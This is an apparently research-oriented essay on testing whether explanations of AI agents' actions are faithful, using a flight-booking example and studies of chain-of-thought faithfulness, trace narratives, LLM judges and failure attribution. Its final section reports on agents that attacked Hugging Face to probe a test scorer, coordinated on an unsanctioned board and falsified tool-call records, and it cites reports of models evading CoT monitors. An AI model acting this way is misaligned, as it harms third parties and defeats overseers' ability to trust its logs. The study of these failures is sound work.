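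Whether an explanation passes a test can depend on its level. "It wanted to save the customer money" predicts a switch to 15:00 when the other flight costs $330. "It kept to the budget" doesn't predict a switch, because both flights are still within $340. The reruns therefore count against the first explanation but not the second.

Explanations in terms of goals also need a definition of a goal. The method that Montese builds on defines an agent's intention as the probability that it will reach a desired state and take the desired action there. Montese points out that this mixes up the agent's aim with what its environment allows. If the 18:00 flight were the only one, the agent might book it nearly every time without preferring evening flights. Montese therefore also computes the highest probability the agent could achieve if it chose every action with that goal. Montese considers it an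 open question whether such explanations stay reliable when the agent contains a language model.

### What an explanation may leave out

The explanation "The 18:00 flight was within budget and the booking succeeded" is true but would mislead the airline because of what it omits. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the rule that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor influenced the decision. Over many test cases, one can record as 0 or 1 whether the factor influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, then calculate the correlation between the two.

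But this correlation also depends on how wordy the explanations are. Suppose someone altered the input in 100 cases, and this changed the decision in 20 of them.

| | Mentioned, of 20 that mattered | Mentioned, of 80 that didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 10 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Long explanations | 19 | 40 | 0.37 |

The short explanations score higher although they miss half the real influences. A customer might prefer them, but an auditor looking for a hidden cause would probably want the long ones. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) identifies this sensitivity to wordiness and proposes another measure, F-AUROC, which accounts for how well a model can trade brevity against completeness.

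Readers have to judge how much influence a factor needs before an explanation should include it, because no measure determines that cut-off. Almost everything in an agent's prompt, even the wording of a tool description, may shift the agent's behaviour slightly, and an explanation that listed it all would be as hard to use as the raw log.

### Correct steps, wrong account of the run

Joining the explanations of each step in a run can fail to explain the run, even when every one of them is right.

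Suppose the airline's lookup tool has a full view and a short view that leaves out the fare class. In this version of the flight run, the agent chooses between flights by price, but it would decline the change if it saw "basic economy". It uses the short view and books the 18:00 flight.

| Step | Action | Explanation | Test of that explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the reservation in the short view | It needed only the old price and time | When the customer also asks about baggage, it opens the full view |
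| 1 | Search for later flights that day | The customer asked for one | When the customer names another day, it searches that day |
| 2 | Book the 18:00 flight | It was the cheaper of the two | At $330, it books the 15:00 flight |
| 3 | Report success | The tool confirmed the booking | When the tool returns an error, it reports a failure |

The trace supports all four explanations, and each one passes a causal test at its own step. Together they still don't explain why the airline has a booking that its policy forbids. The failure began at step 0, when the agent chose the short view, which left the fare class out of the prompt. The explanation of that step correctly gives the agent's reason for the choice but doesn't mention the missing fare class.

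The two kinds of question hold different things fixed. A step's explanation takes the state s_t as given and compares possible actions from there:

P(a_t | do(r_t), s_t) − P(a_t | do(r′_t), s_t)

The run's failure is an outcome Y, and the early action a₀ affects it by changing the later states:

P(Y | do(a₀)) − P(Y | do(a₀′))

In the second formula, the later steps can change. Raising the price at step 2 makes the agent switch from one forbidden booking to another, so Y stays the same. The price explains why the agent chose 18:00 over 15:00, but not why it booked at all, which is what the auditor wants to know.

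The summary that Vineis and colleagues produce draws only on the structured report, so without a requirement about the fare class it can't identify the missing fare class as the problem. *Project Ariadne* is closer to what the auditor needs, because it lets later steps change and compares the final answers. But it alters the agent's written thoughts, whereas the auditor needs to alter a tool call. The airline would have to rerun the agent from step 0 with the full view and see whether it still books.

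## Do an agent's own stated reasons explain what it did?

Asking the flight agent why it booked takes one more message, whereas rerunning it from step 0 takes a test copy of the airline's database and many repeated runs. The agent's answer, a *self-report*, is the easiest kind of explanation to standardise, because any scaffold can request one without access to the model's internals, and formats such as ATIF already have text fields for it.

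Researchers already rely on models' written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

The experiments support treating an agent's stated reasons as a partial explanation of what it did. A reason that an agent writes before acting often affects the action, but the agent may leave out other things that affected it.

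### Reasons before and after the action

The flight agent wrote two self-reports, a note just before booking ("the later one is cheaper, so book it") and a message to the customer afterwards about "the cheapest permitted option". Only the note could have affected the booking, because the message came after it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that a chain of thought plays a role only in systems that use it to reason.

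A justification written afterwards can be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct it. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found features inside the model that worked like a lookup table (roughly, "something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside others that did the arithmetic. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

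Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. A message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could recover roughly a fifth of the log. These low figures are less alarming than they seem, because few developers want a summary that lists every file the agent opened. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts as covering one edit even if the agent made ten.

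The messages also drifted towards the agents' plans. Let R, P and L be the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. The study's index is

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the log. Most reports did not, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans. Reports therefore drift most toward the plan in sessions where a change of plan most needs explaining.

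The index is coarse because it uses only six action types. Suppose the flight agent planned to look up the reservation, check the fare rules and book, but searched for flights instead of checking the rules and then reported that it had checked them. Looking up, checking and searching would all count as "read", so the report would match the plan and the log equally well, and the index would be 0. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether individual claims were true. The model found support for 66 of 99 claims, while hand coding found support for 36, so they drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false.

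Newer agents can be careful when they report what they did. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a session in which GPT-6.1 Sol distinguished between a repair it had proposed and one it had made. But the benchmark's researchers selected which sessions to inspect, so this example doesn't show how often agents are this careful.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested written reasoning by reordering the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but they never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning.

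Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason before answering. They added a hint such as "the answer is C" and checked how often the reasoning acknowledged it:

mention rate = (cases where the model used the hint and mentioned it) / (cases where it used the hint)

Barez and colleagues report that the rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans, in a different study, found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's reasoning training. The two figures for R1 suggest that the rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) makes the same point in its title. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning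 on standard benchmarks without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason.

A low mention rate makes silence nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose some factor, such as the order of the search results, affects 20% of an agent's bookings. The agent mentions it in 25% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If an auditor reads a note that doesn't mention the order, the chance that it mattered anyway is

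(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

The auditor's estimate has fallen only slightly, from 20% to 16%. Under these assumptions, a note that did mention the order would be conclusive. So an auditor can learn much more from what the agent mentions than from what it leaves out.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

A second test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, then checked the answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they showed that models can still answer correctly after such changes. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adapts the test to newer models, whose long drafts often backtrack. The adapted test inserts an altered step, lets the model finish the draft, and checks whether the conclusion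 changes accordingly.

*Project Ariadne* tested a GPT-4o system by contradicting the first step of its reasoning. The system's answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science cases, 92% of general-knowledge cases and 20% of mathematics cases. The paper calls this system an agent, but in the test it only answered questions, without using tools.

The numbers are also hard to trust. The paper mentions a dataset of 500 queries in one place and an audit of 30 reasoning traces in another. The three percentages can't all come from 30 traces, because even with rounding they would require at least 23, 12 and 5 cases respectively, or 40 in total.

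The score is also a questionable measure of faithfulness, because it counts a correction as unfaithful even when the model points out the error. According to the paper, the model often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. If the model writes "that can't be right" and corrects the inserted error, a reader can follow exactly how it reached its answer. Silent corrections are more worrying. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the reasoning gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.

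### Changing what an agent has written

Few experiments have changed an agent's reasoning and then recorded its next action, and the main ones used simple environments. In the most informative, *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, archive the unlocked log files in a file system without touching the locked ones.

Mouseli and Moayedi made two versions of a run's history that differed only in whether one file was locked. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning and recorded whether the model's next command moved the file.

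| The file is | The model wrote its reasoning for | Qwen3-8B moves it, of 114 | Qwen3.5-9B moves it, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | A locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | An unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | An unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Unlocked | A locked file | At most 2 | At most 2 |

Swapping the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's probability of moving the locked file by 43/114 − 0/114 ≈ 0.38, using the causal formula from the previous section. Changing the history but not the reasoning changed the command in at most two pairs.

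When the lock had changed during the run, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. In the original test, editing only the sentences about the lock changed the command in just one pair. The command seems to have followed the plan in the reasoning rather than the stated fact behind it. This matters for an explanation because a reader would probably quote "the file was unlocked" as the agent's reason.

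Two other studies had similar results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved around grids described in text, and their actions followed reasoning that the researchers had transplanted from other decisions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument before each of 400 choices in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The original model followed the wrong argument 81.75% of the time, but only 28.25% of the time after it was trained to judge actions critically. A test that equates faithfulness with following altered reasoning would rate the trained model as less faithful, even though an airline would much prefer an agent that can reject a bad argument.

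### Comparing what an agent states with what it does

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared poker agents' stated decisions with their moves, without altering their reasoning. When software extracted the decision from free text, 22% to 26% of cases were mismatches. Mismatches fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% when the agents wrote the decision on a labelled line. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from errors in the software, which often recorded a move the agent had only considered as its decision.

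The low figures are less impressive than they look, since the agent wrote the decision and the move in the same reply and only had to repeat itself. The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule under which it should raise, but then called instead because its hand was "marginal". A third of its classifiable errors were of this kind, and 99.5% of those erred toward caution.

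*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed a tool with whether they called one. Its index subtracts cases where only the action was right from cases where only the judgement was right. The index was 42.58 for a Qwen3 model without reasoning and 1.96 for the version with reasoning. An index near zero means that the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common, but both could still be frequent.

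### Did the agent decide before it reasoned?

The main evidence against taking an agent's reasoning at face value comes from inside the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. It scored above 0.9 on both benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5.

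They then changed the model's activations to make a tool call more or less likely. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool adjusted the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered one gave reasons for setting the volume to 100.

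This shows that a model's written reasoning can justify a decision without mentioning what caused it, but not that the model had decided before reasoning. A person could probably also predict many of these decisions just by checking whether the listed tools fit the request. The researchers also kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the change may have affected the reasoning, which then affected the decision. Qwen3-4B was easier to influence with reasoning switched on. On one benchmark, the strongest setting induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without.

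*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that just before a model mentioned a candidate answer partway through its reasoning, probes in two model families mostly picked up the upcoming word, not the final answer. The paper also reports a setting where the opposite held. A probe that seems to have found a decision may therefore have found something more short-lived, such as the upcoming word.

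### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain what an agent did without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: changing a reasoning step should matter, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the reasoning should include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound.

The file-system experiment largely meets the first two conditions, at least for one small model. The hint tests show that reasoning often fails the third. The fourth, soundness, seems to be a mistake, because the poker agent's reasoning was unsound but still gave the reader a useful clue about why the agent only called. Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, but then list it among conditions that are "jointly necessary". Their case is strong against treating a chain of thought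 as complete and much weaker against using it as part of an explanation, a use they accept if other methods have validated it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describe readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity to catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main argument for this view, which is that the model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, so the text must carry part of the computation.

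Mouseli and Moayedi's results support that argument for tasks that involve tracking changes. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the locking rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning. In a separate test on saved prompts, replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots gave almost no benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation.

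But a model can compare $290 with $310, or connect "basic economy" to a rule in its prompt, without writing anything down, so the flight booking isn't hard in this sense. Even on a hard task, a model might need to write out the flight times but not its reason for ignoring the policy.

Barez's and Korbak's groups also have partly different uses in mind. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that other researchers distinguish *monitorability* from faithfulness. Someone monitoring for misconduct needs the text to show some sign of it. The airline's auditor needs the text to include everything that mattered to the booking, which is a much stricter requirement.

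Critics of hint tests object that reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. The objection is reasonable, since any explanation omits something and a mention rate doesn't distinguish an incomplete account from a false one. But it doesn't cover accounts that are false, such as one from another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments. The prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4, and the model wrote what looked like a derivation but had worked backwards from the 4 to produce an intermediate value of 0.8.

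### What OpenAI reports about its newest model

Written reasoning may be less useful for explaining the actions of future models. According to the GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted by The Stack, chain-of-thought monitorability showed a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier OpenAI models.

In its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research.

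If OpenAI is right about where the risk lies, that fits the argument about hard tasks, but it also suggests that an agent's runs on simple tasks, such as a flight change, may be harder to explain. But these are a developer's own findings, and they concern detecting misconduct, so they don't measure how complete Astra's ordinary explanations are.

A model's design may also affect whether its reasoning can be read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until reasoning became unreadable. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. An explanation standard that depended on readable reasoning would need something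 like this monitorability standard.

### What a standard should let a self-report count as

A standard should accept self-reports as evidence to be checked, and label them by when the agent wrote them and what kind of claim they make. Wang's results suggest asking for decisions in a labelled field, and Bańka and Chudziak have already shown how to keep checkable claims apart from free text. For the flight agent, the labels might be:

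| Statement | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "The later one is cheaper, so book it" | Stated reason, before the action | Change the prices, and separately the note, and rerun |
| "Cheapest" | Factual claim | Compare with the search results |
| "Permitted" | Factual claim | Compare with the fare class and the policy |
| "I chose" the cheapest option | Stated reason, after the action | Change the prices and rerun |

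A match with the trace should count as evidence only for a factual claim. Both stated reasons should be labeled "untested" until someone has run the check.

The label should also record whether the text is the model's full reasoning or a provider's summary. If the agent never mentioned a factor, such as the fare class, any format should record it as "not mentioned", never as "no influence".

Some self-reports deserve immediate scrutiny. *Mind the GAP* (2026) flags runs in which the reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the agent makes a forbidden tool call anyway. It matches patterns of words, so it will miss unusual phrasing. If the flight agent had written "basic economy can't be changed, but the customer insists" before booking, such a flag could have led the developer straight to the right step, but the note it actually wrote would not have been flagged.

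## How accurate are explanations written from the trace?

The airline can have separate software read the trace and write the explanation, instead of asking the flight agent for its reasons. In one fairly careful test, software wrote accurate step-by-step accounts of question-answering runs. But models are still poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. Also, an accurate account of the steps doesn't establish why the agent took them.

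### From the log to a narrative

Vineis and colleagues explained 548 runs in which agents answered questions using tools such as web search. The questions came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Three agents worked on the same 116 GAIA questions. Vineis and colleagues built two of them: a *ReAct* agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and a *plan-and-act* agent, which plans, acts and reflects in a loop. The third agent's traces came from a public dataset described in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The ReAct and plan-and-act agents also answered 100 HotpotQA questions each.

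The pipeline first converts each log to a standard sequence of steps and labels each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. It then builds the structured report, using code to check every pointer into the trace. Finally, a separate call to the model, the *narrator*, turns the report into prose.

Vineis and colleagues compared this pipeline with two shortcuts. In the *one-pass* version, the model filled in the whole report at once, and the same narrator turned it into prose. In the *direct* version, the model wrote a narrative straight from the trace, without a report. All three versions used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, so the results don't show how much the pipeline would help a stronger model.

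The pipeline produced a narrative for all 548 runs, while direct prompting failed on 99 of them, even with 20 attempts each. Some traces were too long for the free Gemini plan, which accepts about 250,000 tokens, so direct prompting would probably fail less often on a paid plan.

### What the score of 0.816 measures

People wrote reference reports for 32 of the traces, which came from just 12 questions. On average, the pipeline's reports got 81.6% of the requirements right, and the one-pass reports got 6.1%. About three quarters of the one-pass reports got none right.

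The strict marking makes this gap look bigger than it probably is, because one wrong entry makes a whole requirement count as missed. Suppose that each requirement has five entries and that errors are independent. Then

0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82 and 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06

so a model that gets 57% of the individual entries right would score about as badly as the one-pass version did. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how fast small mistakes add up.

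Some of those mistakes may also be bookkeeping errors. In the pipeline, code computes the labels and changes from the statuses, but the one-pass model has to work them out itself. A fairer comparison would have the one-pass model fill in only the statuses and pointers and leave the rest to the same code. Vineis and colleagues don't include that comparison.

People accepted 27 of the 31 narratives based on the one-pass reports as at least partly faithful to the trace, which suggests that the reports weren't as bad as they seem from the 0.061 figure. The narratives' main weakness was leaving things out.

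The annotators who made the reference rightly worked from the original traces, independently of the generated reports, but they used the framework's own categories. The score therefore measures whether software applies those categories as a person would, not whether the categories capture what matters. If neither the annotator nor the software had listed the fare rule as a requirement of the flight run, the report could score a perfect 1 without mentioning it.

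Only one person annotated each trace, so nobody knows how closely two people would agree, and therefore how much improvement over 0.816 is possible.

The average also obscures differences between agents. The pipeline scored 0.904 on ReAct's traces and 0.842 on plan-and-act's, but 0.644 on the eight traces from TRAIL, the only agent that Vineis and colleagues hadn't built. Those traces mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit tool calls, so they offer less external evidence to cite. The lower score would matter to the airline because the pipeline's designers wouldn't have built its agent either, but eight traces are too few for a firm conclusion.

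Finally, every task was a question with a fairly clear goal. Vineis and colleagues chose such tasks because they make it easier to judge whether an agent has met each requirement. An agent that changes a database while following a long policy, like the flight agent, would be a harder test.

### An accurate account is not a cause

The narrative results are easier to interpret than the report scores. People rejected 12 of the 26 direct narratives (46%) as unfaithful to the trace, but none of the pipeline's 32. They still found 73% of the direct narratives reasonably complete, and a customer who had only the narrative would probably have believed many of the unfaithful ones.

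These findings concern only trace faithfulness, because the annotators compared explanations with records and nobody altered a reason and reran an agent. Two agents can act for different reasons and leave the same trace, and by this measure the same explanation would be equally accurate for both.

Readers could easily mistake a description of what the agent did for an explanation of why, because the report describes what the agent "treats as settled". If the flight agent makes the booking, the report can correctly record that it acted as if the policy allowed the change. But "the agent believed that the policy allowed the change" is a guess about the cause, since the agent may never have considered the policy.

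### Can a language model mark the explanations?

People can't read hundreds of traces for every study, so Vineis and colleagues used an LLM judge, Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, for the full set. They first compared its ratings with people's ratings on 86 narratives. The table gives the share of narratives that the judge and the people each rated positively.

| Quality | Marked by | Pipeline (32) | One-pass report (31) | Direct (23) |
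|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | People, against the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Faithful | Judge, against the pipeline's report | 97% | 48% | 26% |
| Complete | People | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Complete | Judge | 94% | 71% | 100% |
| Good overall | People | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Good overall | Judge | 91% | 68% | 83% |

The judge rated 83% of the direct narratives as good overall, while people rated 22% as good. To see how bad this is, one can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

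κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sides' ratings were unrelated. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge and the people agreed on 7 of the 23 direct narratives, so p_o is about 0.30. The people approved 5 and the judge approved 19, which gives a p_e of about 0.32. So κ is about −0.02, which means the judge agreed with the people no more often than expected by chance.

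The judge judged faithfulness better when it could compare the narratives with the pipeline's structured report. It caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful. However, the published percentages imply that it rejected 34 narratives, so 20 of its rejections were false alarms.

The false alarms were also uneven across methods. The judge wrongly rejected 12 of the 27 acceptable one-pass narratives and 7 of the 11 acceptable direct ones, but only 1 of the pipeline's 32 acceptable ones. This is partly because of the test's design, since the pipeline's narratives come from the same report that the judge used as its reference. If another narrative mentions something true that the report omits, the judge may treat it as invented. An airline could use such a judge to pick out narratives for a person to check, but shouldn't use it to compare the pipeline with a competitor.

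On the full set, the judge's scores also barely reflected how much the direct narratives left out. People rated the pipeline's narratives 0.85 points higher for completeness on a four-point scale, but the judge rated them only 0.07 points higher.

Other studies from 2026 report much higher agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge matched a human on about 96% of 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8 (κ of about 0.90). The judge disagreed with the human about as often as it disagreed with itself on a second attempt. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement and a κ of 0.89 on 100 runs by phone agents. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which also tests phone agents, four annotators marked 128 runs, and κ was at least 0.64 for each annotator.

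The difference seems to come mostly from the question the judge has to answer. These benchmarks break a task into explicit criteria that a run either meets or doesn't, such as whether the agent looked up the fare class. A judge asked whether an explanation is good has to decide what matters, and fluent prose may sway it.

In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about answer quality, but on only 83% of verdicts about faithfulness. A smaller judge also reached 89% on quality, but only 76% on faithfulness. Good agreement on quality therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement on faithfulness, and a judge has to be tested on faithfulness before it is used to assess it.

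Long runs are harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that agents operating a computer can take hundreds of steps in a run, each of which depends on the steps before it. In *PAUSE* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed well with people about whether agents had completed their tasks, but GPT-5-mini agreed less, especially on hard tasks. In most of these studies, the people who built the benchmark also tested their own judge, so independent tests would be welcome.

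### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A developer at the airline needs to know which step to fix, and an accurate summary may not show that. Researchers call finding this step *failure attribution*, and they usually define the step as the earliest one whose error caused the failure. *Step accuracy* is how often a method names that step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it names the right agent in a system with several. The flight run has only one agent, so any method would have 100% agent accuracy on it.

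The first results were poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find every error in a trace, not only the decisive one. People found 841 errors in 148 traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on research traces and 5.0% on coding traces for identifying both the location and type of an error. Scores fell as traces got longer, and the coding traces were too long for the context windows of three of the eight models.

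Gemini's scores for location alone were higher, at 54.6% and 23.8%, but they may overstate how well it finds errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines location accuracy as the share of *predicted* error locations that are correct. By this definition, a method could score 100% by naming one obvious error and missing all the others, and the average trace has nearly six. A random pick would also be right about 29% of the time, because errors occur in 575 of the dataset's 1,987 spans (its recorded operations).

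These models are well over a year old, and methods have improved. *FALAT* (2026) searches for the source of a failure by following the dependencies between steps. Its step accuracy is 46.0% on algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 without the search. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant parts of the trace, then applies an existing attribution method, which brings step accuracy to 50.0% and agent accuracy to 72.3%. The same filter raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points.

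The studies use different models and perhaps different test runs, so the rise from 14% to 50% isn't an exact measure of progress. But even with the best result, the developer would look at the wrong step half the time.

Some studies, including *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), report a score that counts near misses alongside exact accuracy. On the hand-crafted runs, *FALAT* gets within five steps of the right one up to 53.4% of the time. That is useful in a run of 200 steps, because it narrows the search to about eleven. It would be meaningless in the flight run, where all the steps are within five of each other.

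It isn't clear why models find this so hard. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a model encodes the right step internally but fails to report it. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's hidden states (its internal activations) distinguish root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent. They then trained a separate encoder to make the difference clearer. So the hidden states may contain some of the information, but not in a form that anyone can read directly.

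The labels may also be part of the problem. In the flight run, one annotator might choose step 1, when the agent searched for flights although it had the fare class and the policy. Another might choose step 2, because searching does no harm and the agent could still have declined. If careful annotators would disagree like this, a step accuracy of 100% isn't a sensible goal. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, and tries to do without them.

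### A much higher score on artificial failures

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reports that a simple program found the root cause in 94.9% of 550 cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. The program links each action to the earlier actions it depends on, works backwards from the visible error, and ranks the possible causes by a weighted score. It takes 0.12 seconds per trace and doesn't use a language model.

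The cases were synthetic, with 8 to 15 steps and one planted fault each. Because the faults were planted, Wang could check that removing the fault prevented the error. The labels therefore identify the cause of the error, which a person's reading of a log can't guarantee. But the generator put 60% of the faults at steps 2 and 3, and a step's position makes up 70% of the program's score. Using position alone gave the right answer in 87.3% of cases.

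Wang argues that this isn't only an artefact, since early decisions shape everything that follows in real systems too. That is plausible, and the program found 92.7% of the faults at step 7 or later, so it wasn't just picking early steps. But the published formula doesn't explain the result. Two of the four position features are a step's relative position and one minus that position. After scaling, these two always add up to 1, so they can't favour any step when the program averages them. The released code may work differently from the formula.

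Real failures also commonly have more than one plausible root cause, as Wang concedes, and this was true of 12 of the program's 28 misses. In the flight run, for example, either a tool that checked fares or a more careful model would have prevented the booking. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes several related methods, including one that traces the flow of information between agents backwards and another that checks each step against a list of known failure types. Until someone tests AgentTrace on real runs, its 94.9% shouldn't be compared with the 50% above.

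### Explaining more than a thousand runs at once

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tries to explain why. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

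METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Several kinds of evidence support this. The agents often said so in their reasoning. Many were already sure that their task was impossible to solve legitimately, and the group had worked out what answer the scorer expected. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer illegitimately.

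That belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could simply have submitted the answer. Their behaviour makes little sense without the false belief, which was visible in the raw reasoning and the messages. An investigator who knew only how the scorer really worked could easily have missed it.

The motives of individual agents are less certain. METR had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several tags. Of the 100, 97 had a tag for access to the scorer or information about it, 89 for finding solutions or other agents' records, 66 for gaining shared resources and 21 for helping their peers. At least 86 agents therefore had both of the top two tags, so the tags alone can't show which of those motives mattered more. When an analyst picked one main motive for each agent, it was the scorer for about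 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail.

The tags also summarise what the agents wrote, so they are stated reasons, and nobody has tested them by intervention. The obvious test would be to rerun some agents after telling them that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, and see whether they still join the attack. METR couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't query, since OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

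In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it notes that more skilful falsification might not be detectable from the transcript. An explanation can agree perfectly with a falsified record and still be wrong about the run. Anyone who relies on trace faithfulness therefore needs to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

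Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An airline could check its own logs the same way, by picking bookings at random and looking for the tool call that made each one.

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these analysts missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was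 deceptive, and a second analyst, reviewing the same action, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern.

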